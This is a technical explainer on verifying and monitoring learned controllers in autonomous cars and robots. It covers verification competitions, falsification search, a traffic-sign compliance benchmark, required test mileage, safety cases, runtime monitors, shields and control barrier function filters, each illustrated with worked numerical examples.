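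These were ten selected properties. A network that passed them all could still differ from the table in other encounters.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The competition still includes these networks, each with 300 neurons, but allows only 116 seconds per check.

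### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 checks in its main track. The results of three of them show how much harder it is to prove a property than to find a fault:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Checks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| SuperSimple (a deliberately simple baseline) | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

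SuperSimple looks for counterexamples by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

The winner solved 94% of the checks, but this figure does not measure how many real-world problems it could solve. The competing teams voted on the benchmarks for the main track, and nearly a third of the checks came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers.

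The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network was to check, because some checks of the largest one allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, a type of network closer to those in modern driving systems, had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The driving model in the Highway Code experiment started from a network with about 2 billion parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models of this kind directly.

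The sets of inputs are often tiny too. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the verifier must prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. In another, for traffic signs, the verifier checks each network only on small variations of three photographs. The most accurate of these networks recognised 96% of German test images but only 81.5% of Chinese ones, a difference that no proof about three German photographs would reveal.

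Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in an image. It classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that its answer would stay correct under such changes for only 35% of the images.

#### Errors in the verifiers

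Verifiers are programs and can contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and the winner did so once. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, so teams have good reason not to guess.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. A result very close to the limit can change with the software or the chip, so the organisers used the same software to check every counterexample. A carmaker would have to make sure that its proof still held on the chip in the car.

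Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the second-placed verifier over two months, largely with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it, but few people would want to accept a safety proof just because such a program produced it. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

A car's steering and braking change what it senses next, so a proof about one decision does not cover a manoeuvre. Closed-loop analysis follows the network and the vehicle together:

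1. Start with a set of possible positions and speeds.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's commands for every state in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the vehicle could reach.
4. Repeat for each control step, and check that no set includes an unsafe state.

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a network controls the speed of a car, and the car ahead suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its car travels in 1.4 seconds. That is about 52 metres at the starting speed of about 30 m/s. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart. All four tools proved that the network meets this requirement, each in less than four seconds.

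A similar analysis of a relative of ACAS Xu shows why the surroundings matter. The aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below, and networks advise the pilot once a second. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The result depends on the initial descent and on how the pilot follows the advice:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot responds with medium acceleration | Pilot responds with the worst permitted acceleration |
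|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 | Violation | Violation |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot but not with another. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft would be less than 98 feet apart after two seconds even if the pilot pulled up as hard as the model allows from the first second. No advice could meet the requirement in that case, so retraining the networks would not prevent the violations.

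A proof also depends on the model of the machine. Three tools proved that a controller for balancing a pendulum met its requirement, on the assumption that it acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool modelled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation. Engineers therefore have to check that the timing in the proof matches the machine's.

No network in the comparison had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, and none of the tools solved a spacecraft docking problem. The tools slightly overestimate the set of reachable states at each step, much as the interval bounds overestimated *y*, and these errors can grow until the result is useless. Training a robot to tolerate uncertainty about its state can make verification easier. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation robot and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained this way.

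The controllers in these problems also receive distances and speeds as numbers. To verify a car that drives by camera, someone would have to model how the image changes as the car moves.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" is different

The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks have physical meanings, so engineers can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few ranges of values. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a high-definition camera frame contains more than six million numbers. No set of ranges for those numbers separates the frames with a pedestrian from those without. An exact formula for the frames with a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so a trained network would be unnecessary.

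In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that nobody can fully specify an open environment such as a public road, because it changes over time and contains conditions that engineers do not know about.

One substitute is to start from a photograph and allow small changes to every pixel. The competition includes a simplified object detector that must still find the same object, with enough confidence, after any such change. This is useful against camera noise, but a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than the permitted amount. The property also doesn't cover people the detector missed in the original photograph.

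Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator produces a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every input in a small range. This gives the input a clear meaning again, but the proof covers only the pictures that this generator can produce, which may not include someone pushing a bicycle.

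Engineers can also divide a requirement among the parts of a system. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a system to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees, which involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and carrying it out. A team might prove that the planning software always stops in time if it receives the pedestrian's position to within half a metre. It would then have to test how often the perception software is that accurate. Zheng and colleagues recommend dividing requirements this way and stating explicitly what each part assumes and provides. They also warn that a proven property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to a requirement on the whole system. An end-to-end network may not have separate parts among which to divide the requirement.

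### Searching for the worst scenario

If engineers can't prove that a system meets a formal requirement, they can search for a scenario in which it violates the requirement. Falsification does this by searching for the scenario with the lowest robustness value, a number that becomes negative when a run violates the requirement. The engineers choose which features of a scenario can vary and within what limits. A search program then repeatedly runs a simulation, calculates the robustness value, and uses the results so far to choose the next scenario.

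Suppose a pedestrian steps out ahead of a car, and the car must stop at least one metre short. The car's speed can vary from 8 to 13 m/s, and the pedestrian can appear 20 to 40 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The robustness value is the distance between the stopped car and the pedestrian, minus the required metre.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Robustness value (m) |
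|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 20 | −1.6 |

The car passes the first three runs, so a record of only passes and failures would not distinguish them. The values show that higher speed and shorter distance both bring the car closer to a violation, so the search moves in that direction and finds one on the fourth run. A formula would have given the answer directly here, but a simulation of a learned driver has no such formula.

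Engineers have to set the limits on the scenario carefully. If the pedestrian could appear five metres ahead, the search would quickly find collisions that no driver could avoid, and engineers would learn nothing about the software. They also have to replay the worst scenarios by some other means, because a search for extreme results tends to find the simulator's errors as well as the car's.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. It may settle on a scenario where every small change makes the outcome safer, while a much worse scenario lies elsewhere. Some faults also give no warning, such as a detector that misses people only in one colour of coat at dusk, because nearby scenarios may all have high robustness values. The verification competition includes networks whose creators hid counterexamples from standard search methods.

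Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and searches near the most extreme ones for a violation of the property being checked. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's description of these results as high-confidence but unsound, meaning that the verdict can be wrong even if the program works as designed.

### Testing compliance with 34 traffic signs

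Driving systems are better compared on a fixed set of scenarios than through a search, because every system then faces the same situations. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *TrafficSignBench*. They wrote an automatic checker for each of 34 Russian traffic signs and placed the signs on real road layouts, mostly from Moscow. Between 84% and 100% of the signs have an equivalent in each of the six other countries they examined.

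The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations. At a give-way sign, other cars arrive just as the tested car reaches the junction. Where a sign prohibits a turn or entry to a road, the shortest route to the destination uses that turn or road. There are 29 types of scenario, with 200 test scenes each.

The main score is the percentage of scenes in which a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The researchers tested 17 planners: eight standard ones, the same eight with added code that enforces the sign, and one they retrained. The table gives a selection.

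| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a hand-written rule for following other cars | 14.6% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, trained by imitation | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after retraining | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with added code for the signs | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

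The standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0% overall. They had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores reflect missing information at least as much as a conflict between learned behaviour and a known requirement. IDM, which is not learned from data, scored about as low as the learned planners.

More common measures would have missed the problem. CaRL reached its destination in 74% of scenes, more often than any other standard planner, but scored lowest on reaching it legally.

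To retrain PlanT-2, Smirnova and colleagues ran the planners with the added code on separate maps and kept the drives in which the vehicle obeyed the sign and reached its destination. They then trained PlanT-2 to imitate these drives, with the type of sign as an extra input. When they removed the sign input in 580 scenes, the score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which is good evidence that the planner had learned to use the signs rather than just becoming more cautious.

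The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of all test scenes, but this figure understates its failures, because a car that crashes before it reaches the forbidden road has not broken the rule. For one routing sign, the planner complied in 100% of the scenes but collided in 37.5% of them and left the road in 28.5%. Compliance was only about 81% at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the car has to respond to other people.

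The same checkers selected the training drives and scored the test, so a mistake in a checker could go unnoticed, as in the Highway Code experiment. Because the planners received the signs as data, the benchmark does not test whether a car can detect a sign. It also largely omits conflicts between rules, since each scenario concentrates on one rule.

### How many miles are enough?

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because a rare failure may not have had time to appear. Suppose a car fails at random at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is approximately e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence, a company has to drive far enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

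e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* miles without a failure is about 3/*n*. Showing that a car fails less than once per million miles therefore takes about 3 million miles without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one per million, about one test programme in 20 would complete that distance without a failure. A single failure raises the required distance to about 4.7 million miles.

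Rarer events require many more test miles. Showing that failures happen no more than once per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a failure, or 30 years for a hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year. Cruise estimated how rarely a collision like the one in San Francisco would recur. Testing that estimate by the same standard would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles, far more than its cars had driven.

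Leahy and colleagues point out that gathering enough data on real roads would mean operating unverified systems for a long time. Their example is a limit of one accident per million hours. By the rule of three, a hundred cars driving day and night would have to go more than three years without an accident to support the claim that they meet this limit. The conventional solution is to work out how reliable each component must be and test the components separately.

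The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Three million miles on motorways provide almost no evidence about how a vehicle behaves near school buses. If a requirement applies only in certain situations, it is better to count those situations. For example, 3,000 encounters with a stopped school bus and no violation would put an upper limit of about one per 1,000 encounters on the violation rate, provided the encounters are independent. In TrafficSignBench, the routing sign with 100% compliance was tested in 200 scenes, which suggests an upper limit of 1.5% on violations. But those scenes used only 20 maps, with ten variations each, so if a failure depends mainly on the map, the limit is closer to 15%.

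The software must stay the same too. Waymo's cars began to leave stopped school buses too early after a new release, and no number of correct stops by the previous version could have ruled that out. A company that updates its software every month can't collect 3 million miles on each version with a small test fleet. To count miles driven on earlier versions, it needs evidence that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

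### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of this evidence is sufficient by itself, so engineers combine it in a safety case. AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, sets out how to do this in six stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that finds and classifies road signs. For stop signs, the stages might raise these questions:

| Stage | Question about the detector |
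|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What could happen in this car, on these roads, if the detector misses a stop sign? |
| 2. Requirements | How often may it miss one, from what distance and in what weather? |
| 3. Data | Do the training and test images cover those conditions? |
| 4. Learning | Why should this network and this training method meet the requirements? |
| 5. Verification | Does the network meet them on images that it did not train on? |
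| 6. Deployment | Does the car still meet its own safety requirements with the network installed? |

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram with a claim at the top, such as "the detector is safe enough for town streets in daylight". They divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence, and attach the assumptions and context to the claims that depend on them. A proof about small pixel changes could support a claim about camera noise at stage 5, while test drives could provide evidence for stage 6. If a test fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images of signs in rain.

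The diagram is most useful for exposing weak steps. Suppose the detector is allowed to miss a stop sign on at most one in 10,000 approaches. In tests it misses the sign in 1% of single images, and the car takes ten images on each approach. The chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero, if the errors are independent. But a branch that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next. A good safety case states the independence assumption separately in the diagram, so that a reviewer can reject it. The team would then need better evidence, such as 30,000 varied approaches without a miss.

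#### Objections to relying on a safety case

A convincing safety case can still be wrong. Rueß and Burton argue that the gap between what engineers intend and what they manage to specify reduces confidence that a safety case reflects the system's actual safety. If nobody thought of pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, as happened at Uber, the case will contain no claim about them, even though all its other claims may be true. Rueß and Burton call their paper provocative and say that many of its claims still need support, but this one fits the crash records well.

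AMLAS is mainly for networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional networks, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as large language models. Much of the method could probably be adapted to a driving model built on a language model, but a company that did so could not show that its safety argument was complete just by citing AMLAS.

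AMLAS also provides argument templates, which save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong place can be dangerous. A team may fill in a whole template without asking whether it suits their car. The company selling the car usually writes the safety case too, so it has a reason to stop looking for problems once the argument seems strong enough. An independent reviewer with access to the test data can reduce that risk, but may overlook the same situations as the company.

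Without a safety case, a regulator might receive a competition score, a mileage total and some videos, with no explanation of why they show that the risk is acceptable. The written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge, but it has to be updated when the software changes. In July 2025, Waymo could have argued that its cars did not pull away from stopped school buses to clear the way. That claim was false after the August release, and only new tests of the same behaviour could have revealed this before the new software was used on the road.

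## What can a runtime monitor detect and prevent?

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a vehicle or robot while it operates. Engineers don't have to foresee every situation before release, because the monitor only has to assess the current one. But it must do so within a fraction of a second, using sensor data that may be wrong. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) warns that an autonomous system can fail because of a "reality gap" between the real world and the models engineers use at design time. A monitor may catch the effects of that gap during operation.

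To prevent a violation, a monitor must be able to both detect it and change the machine's actions in time. The monitor in the field test of 20 Chinese driving systems only reported what the cars did wrong.

### Monitors of behaviour

A behaviour monitor compares what a machine does, or is about to do, with a requirement. If engineers have written the requirement in signal temporal logic, the monitor can calculate the robustness value as the data arrive. At a stop sign, however, the verdict is final only when the car crosses the line, which is too late, so the monitor has to predict the violation. It can calculate the deceleration needed to stop at the line, *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is the car's speed and *d* is its distance from the line, and raise an alarm when this approaches the brakes' maximum.

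The best-known rule of this kind for collisions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It requires a car to stay at least this far behind the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

Here, *v* is the car's speed and *ρ* is its reaction time, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle ahead travels at speed *u* and brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

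For a stationary obstacle, *u* is zero. The table shows the result for a car that travels at 15 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Situation | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, no acceleration while reacting | 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m |
| Stationary obstacle, car still accelerating at 2 m/s² while reacting | 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 = 29.1 m |
| Vehicle ahead also at 15 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s², no acceleration while reacting | 26.25 − 14.06 = 12.2 m |

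*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) states that RSS rules out accidents if every road user meets its responsibilities and perception is reliable. Both are strong conditions. A behaviour monitor also misses anything its requirements leave out. For example, one that checks only distances raises no alarm when a car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction.

### When the monitor shares the car's perception

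Suppose a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead and the car's detector misses it. The planning software keeps driving at 15 m/s. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same detector, the list is empty, and the monitor has no distance to compare with the car's stopping distance of 26.25 metres. The car reaches the obstacle in 2.7 seconds. In that time, a monitor that runs ten times a second checks the car 26 times and finds nothing wrong.

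A late detection is only slightly better. If the obstacle appears on the list at 15 metres, the monitor raises an alarm at once, but the car travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. It is still moving at 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) when it hits the obstacle.

A separate sensor helps a monitor to the extent that its errors are independent of the main sensor's. Suppose the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor's own LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both sensors miss one obstacle in 100,000. But if half of the camera's misses happen in fog that also makes the LiDAR miss the obstacle, both miss at least one in 2,000, or at least 50 times as many as with independent errors.

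Waymo's school-bus incidents show the same difference. In the recalled behaviour, the cars had presumably detected the bus, so a monitor with the rule "stay stopped while the signals are active" could have kept them stopped, provided the system still registered the signals. In the January 2026 case, a monitor that relied on the remote worker's wrong answer would have let the car proceed.

### Monitors of design assumptions

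The 26.25-metre figure assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 35.6 metres. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure will raise its alarm at 26.25 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. Engineers can therefore add a monitor that checks whether these assumptions hold.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, built a runtime monitor for a simulated service robot. They first used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a simplified model, to verify that the robot would never drive into an obstacle. The verification assumed a top speed for moving obstacles, which was 0.2 m/s in their tests. During operation, the monitor compared the speeds that the robot observed with this limit, and the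 robot braked if an obstacle was faster.

The monitor prevented some collisions that the original proof did not cover, but the robot still collided when it reacted only to obstacles very close to it or when the obstacles were much too fast. If the robot needs two seconds to stop, an obstacle approaching at 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s covers 1 metre in that time instead of 0.4, so the robot has to detect the broken assumption at least 0.6 metres earlier than it had planned to start braking.

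Some assumptions are also harder to check than those about speed. A car can measure an approaching vehicle's speed from far away, but it may detect little about the road's grip until its tyres are close to slipping. Engineers can also monitor only the assumptions they know they have made. At Uber, for example, engineers would have had to notice the assumption that pedestrians use crossings before they could monitor it.

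### Monitors of unfamiliar input

The third kind of monitor estimates whether the current input resembles the training data. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set using recordings of familiar situations. The score may measure how far the input lies from the training examples, how much the outputs of several networks differ, or how uncertain a single network's prediction is.

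Suppose a driving network assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three possible paths. Its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.39. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. A monitor could slow the car in the second case.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on 160 simulated routes, about half of which contained unusual situations. The monitor slowed the car when the scores of the possible paths were too close together. The share of routes the car completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 46.3%, while its overall driving score, which also reflects infractions, barely changed. The researchers were comparing this monitor with their own system, so a team that specialised in uncertainty might have tuned it better.

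A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs may raise an alarm at a lorry with an odd paint pattern, even though the car would have handled it well. A network can also give a wrong output with high confidence. More importantly for specification conflicts, learned violations often happen in familiar situations. If most drivers in the training data rolled through stop signs, the car may do the same, and the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm because an ordinary stop sign is a familiar input.

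A milder use of uncertainty is to adjust how strictly another safeguard acts. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious as the driving network's confidence falls. In experiments on small racing cars, which the researchers call preliminary, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter inside the design domain and was as safe as the most cautious one outside it.

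### What false alarms cost

Suppose a monitor checks a car ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.01% of checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about one every 17 minutes. If each alarm causes emergency braking, few passengers will want to ride in the car, and the driver behind may run into it. If the monitor is needed once in 100 hours, there are 360 false alarms for every useful one.

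To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, a monitor that runs ten checks a second can make no more than one error in 36 million checks. Engineers could instead require three alarms in a row, but errors a tenth of a second apart are seldom independent. Waiting for two more checks also adds a 0.2-second delay, in which a car at 15 m/s travels another 3 metres.

Handing control to a human driver has a drawback: as Jackson and colleagues point out, people's attention declines when they have little to do but watch.

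### Three ways to intervene

#### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture runs two controllers in parallel, one that performs well but may contain neural networks nobody can verify, and one simple enough for engineers to verify. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an example of this idea. Its main controller is complex, and a secondary one uses the older 747's control laws to keep the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand.

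Engineers first define the safe region, which contains the states that meet the safety requirement. They then define a smaller recovery region within it, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor hands control to the simple controller at the boundary of the recovery region. For the stationary obstacle, the simple controller might only brake at 6 m/s². The boundary is 26.25 metres from the obstacle if the car drives at 15 m/s, and 13.3 metres if it drives at 10 m/s. A monitor that checks ten times a second should switch 1.5 metres earlier at the higher speed, because the car can travel that far between two checks.

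With Simplex, engineers only need to verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switch. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller may propose any action but can carry it out only while the safety conditions hold. The disadvantage is that the car loses all its learned abilities at once when the simple controller takes over. It may stop safely in front of a fallen branch but then be unable to drive around it. The fallback must also be safe. Braking to a halt usually is in town, but it can be dangerous on a railway crossing.

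#### Replacing single actions

A shield lets the learned controller select actions and replaces only those that would break a requirement. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state. If the machine could still stay safe from that state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a permitted one. For example, if the selected action would take the warehouse robot into the zone reserved for people, the shield might make the robot turn left instead. Unlike constrained training, a shield can rule out an individual violation, as long as its prediction is right.

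*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes two drawbacks of shielding. Checking every action takes time, especially if the robot can choose from a continuous range of movements. The substitute action may also serve the task badly, even if it is close to the original. For example, a robot whose shield turns it left may turn right again a moment later, and repeat this until its battery runs out without entering the forbidden zone.

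Corsi and colleagues try to reduce both drawbacks by proving in advance where the robot needs no shield. They split the robot's control system into a large model and a small network with two layers of 32 units. The large model processes the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to the small network. The small network also receives distances directly from the robot's LiDAR (11 in the indoor tests) and selects the action. A verifier then searches for regions of LiDAR readings in which the small network acts safely whatever numbers the large model sends. The shield runs only outside these regions. The proof is probabilistic, so a small part of a region that passed could still be unsafe.

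In 18 trials with a physical robot, the shielded system had no collisions, while the unshielded one collided in 27.8% of trials. The shield did not raise the success rate, which was 61.1% for both systems, perhaps because the robot got stuck where it would otherwise have crashed. By the rule of three, 18 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as about 17%.

#### Making the smallest correction

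A control barrier function is a number *h* that is positive while the machine is in the safe set, zero at its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Among all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to what the learned controller asked for.

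Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, and let *h* be its distance from the wall minus 0.5. Driving towards the wall at speed *v* reduces *h* by *v* every second, so the inequality becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. The table uses *α* = 1 per second.

| Distance from the wall | *h* | Learned controller's command | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
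| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.5 m/s | 0 m/s |

With a larger *α*, the filter intervenes later but the robot has to brake harder. With *α* = 10, the robot could keep driving at 1.5 m/s until it was 0.15 metres from the limit, but would then have to brake at 15 m/s². If its brakes can't do that, no command satisfies the inequality and the guarantee fails. For heavier or faster machines, engineers therefore have to include the braking distance in *h*.

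### A full-size car with a safety filter

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter on an electric passenger car near the limit of its grip. The filter's *h* is itself a trained network that estimates how close the car will come to the edge of a marked corridor over the next 12 seconds if it steers and brakes as well as possible against disturbances. The filter considers 129 commands and, from those that satisfy a step-by-step version of the inequality, selects the one closest to the driver's. If none do, a separate recovery policy takes over.

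A professional driver then tried to force the car out of the corridor, reaching 20.8 m/s and accelerations of almost 1 g, but the car stayed inside in every session. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction. A high rate is expected when the driver is trying to leave, and the filter changed only 15% of the commands where the safety margin was largest.

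The result is impressive, but the requirement applied only to the car's centre of gravity, so a car 1.9 metres wide could have almost a metre of its body over the edge without violating it. The network also gives no proof of safety, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge.

It is less clear how much the filter slows the car. When an automatic racing controller drove, lap times on one course varied by 3.1% between three versions of the filter, but there was no unfiltered lap for comparison. In simulation, the researchers had deliberately tuned this kind of controller to drive too aggressively, and without the filter it left the track in every run.

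In simulation, the filter also depended on the value it assumed for the road's grip. With the correct value, 0.92, no run left the track. The car left the track in 40% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too low, and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. Even a cautious underestimate could cause failures, because the filter's corrections could push the car off the track when it had more grip than assumed. Tests on the physical car covered only smaller errors, and the car stayed on the track in all of them.

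### A robot arm around moving objects

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a control barrier function to stop a robot arm from knocking over objects unrelated to its task. Because the gripper, wrist and forearm can all hit something, the filter encloses them in five ellipsoids and the object in a sixth. It then corrects each command to keep the arm's ellipsoids clear of the object's. A camera tracks the object as it moves.

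| Result over six simulated conditions | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Runs that completed the task | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Runs that completed the task without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The filter barely reduced the number of completed tasks and prevented more than half of the collisions. A physical robot arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

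More than a quarter of the simulated runs still ended in a collision, even though the inequality is supposed to keep the machine in the safe set. Agarwal explains that the guarantee assumes a fixed object, exact measurements and continuous control. The real system estimates the object's shape from camera images and updates its position only every fifth step. At 20 steps a second and an object speed of 50 mm/s, the object can move 12.5 mm between updates. The elbow and upper arm are also unprotected.

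The filter also carries out the learned controller's original command when no command satisfies all the constraints. This keeps the robot working but removes the protection when the filter has found no safe option. Stopping the arm would often be better, though a stationary arm can be in the way of a moving object.

### Why some monitors improve performance

A monitor that can only brake tends to leave the car stuck. In the simulations in *AutoAgent0*, braking according to RSS reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. The paper also presents its own system, built in stages on top of an existing driving network, with a rule-based checker that rejects paths that would cause a collision or leave the road.

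| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the rule-based checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better perception for the checker | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with true data about the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The checker alone prevented 79% of collisions but slightly reduced the success rate. Better perception improved both, because the checker missed fewer pedestrians and reacted to fewer obstacles that did not exist. The recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle, got more cars to their destination but nearly tripled the collisions compared with the row above. Reporting only the success rate would hide the increase in collisions. The recovery system relies on a large vision-language model that takes seconds to decide, so a real car would need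 a safe place to wait.

In other experiments, both safety and performance improved. *CoSafe* (2026), which coordinates interventions across the vehicles in a simulated scene, reduced violations by 87.8% and raised the average driving score by 70%. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) filtered the movements of a whole robot arm and raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The arm also completed more tasks.

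These gains are plausible because a crash usually ends the task, so preventing crashes gives a system that crashes often more chances to finish. On a system that seldom crashes, the same filter would help little and could still cause false alarms. The large percentages are therefore due as much to weak original controllers as to effective monitors.

### The Certified Control argument

Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for an autonomous car cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough to verify by proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions.

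A LiDAR monitor might be designed to brake if more than 10% of the laser reflections come from within the stopping distance. It would ignore a motorcycle that covers 8% of the view, and heavy snow may still stop the car on an empty road. Raising the threshold would reduce false stops but make the monitor miss more obstacles, and lowering it would do the reverse. To avoid both errors, the monitor has to distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles, which takes complex perception software that is difficult to verify. The problem is worse with cameras, because the monitor would generally need a neural network.

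By this reasoning, no existing monitor is sensitive, tolerant and verifiable at once. Automatic emergency braking is not sensitive enough, because it may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only by relying on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

#### Checking evidence instead of perceiving

Jackson and colleagues propose Certified Control, a design in which the main system handles perception but must submit a certificate before each action. The certificate contains the proposed action and sensor readings that show it to be safe. The sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main system can select from them but cannot fabricate any.

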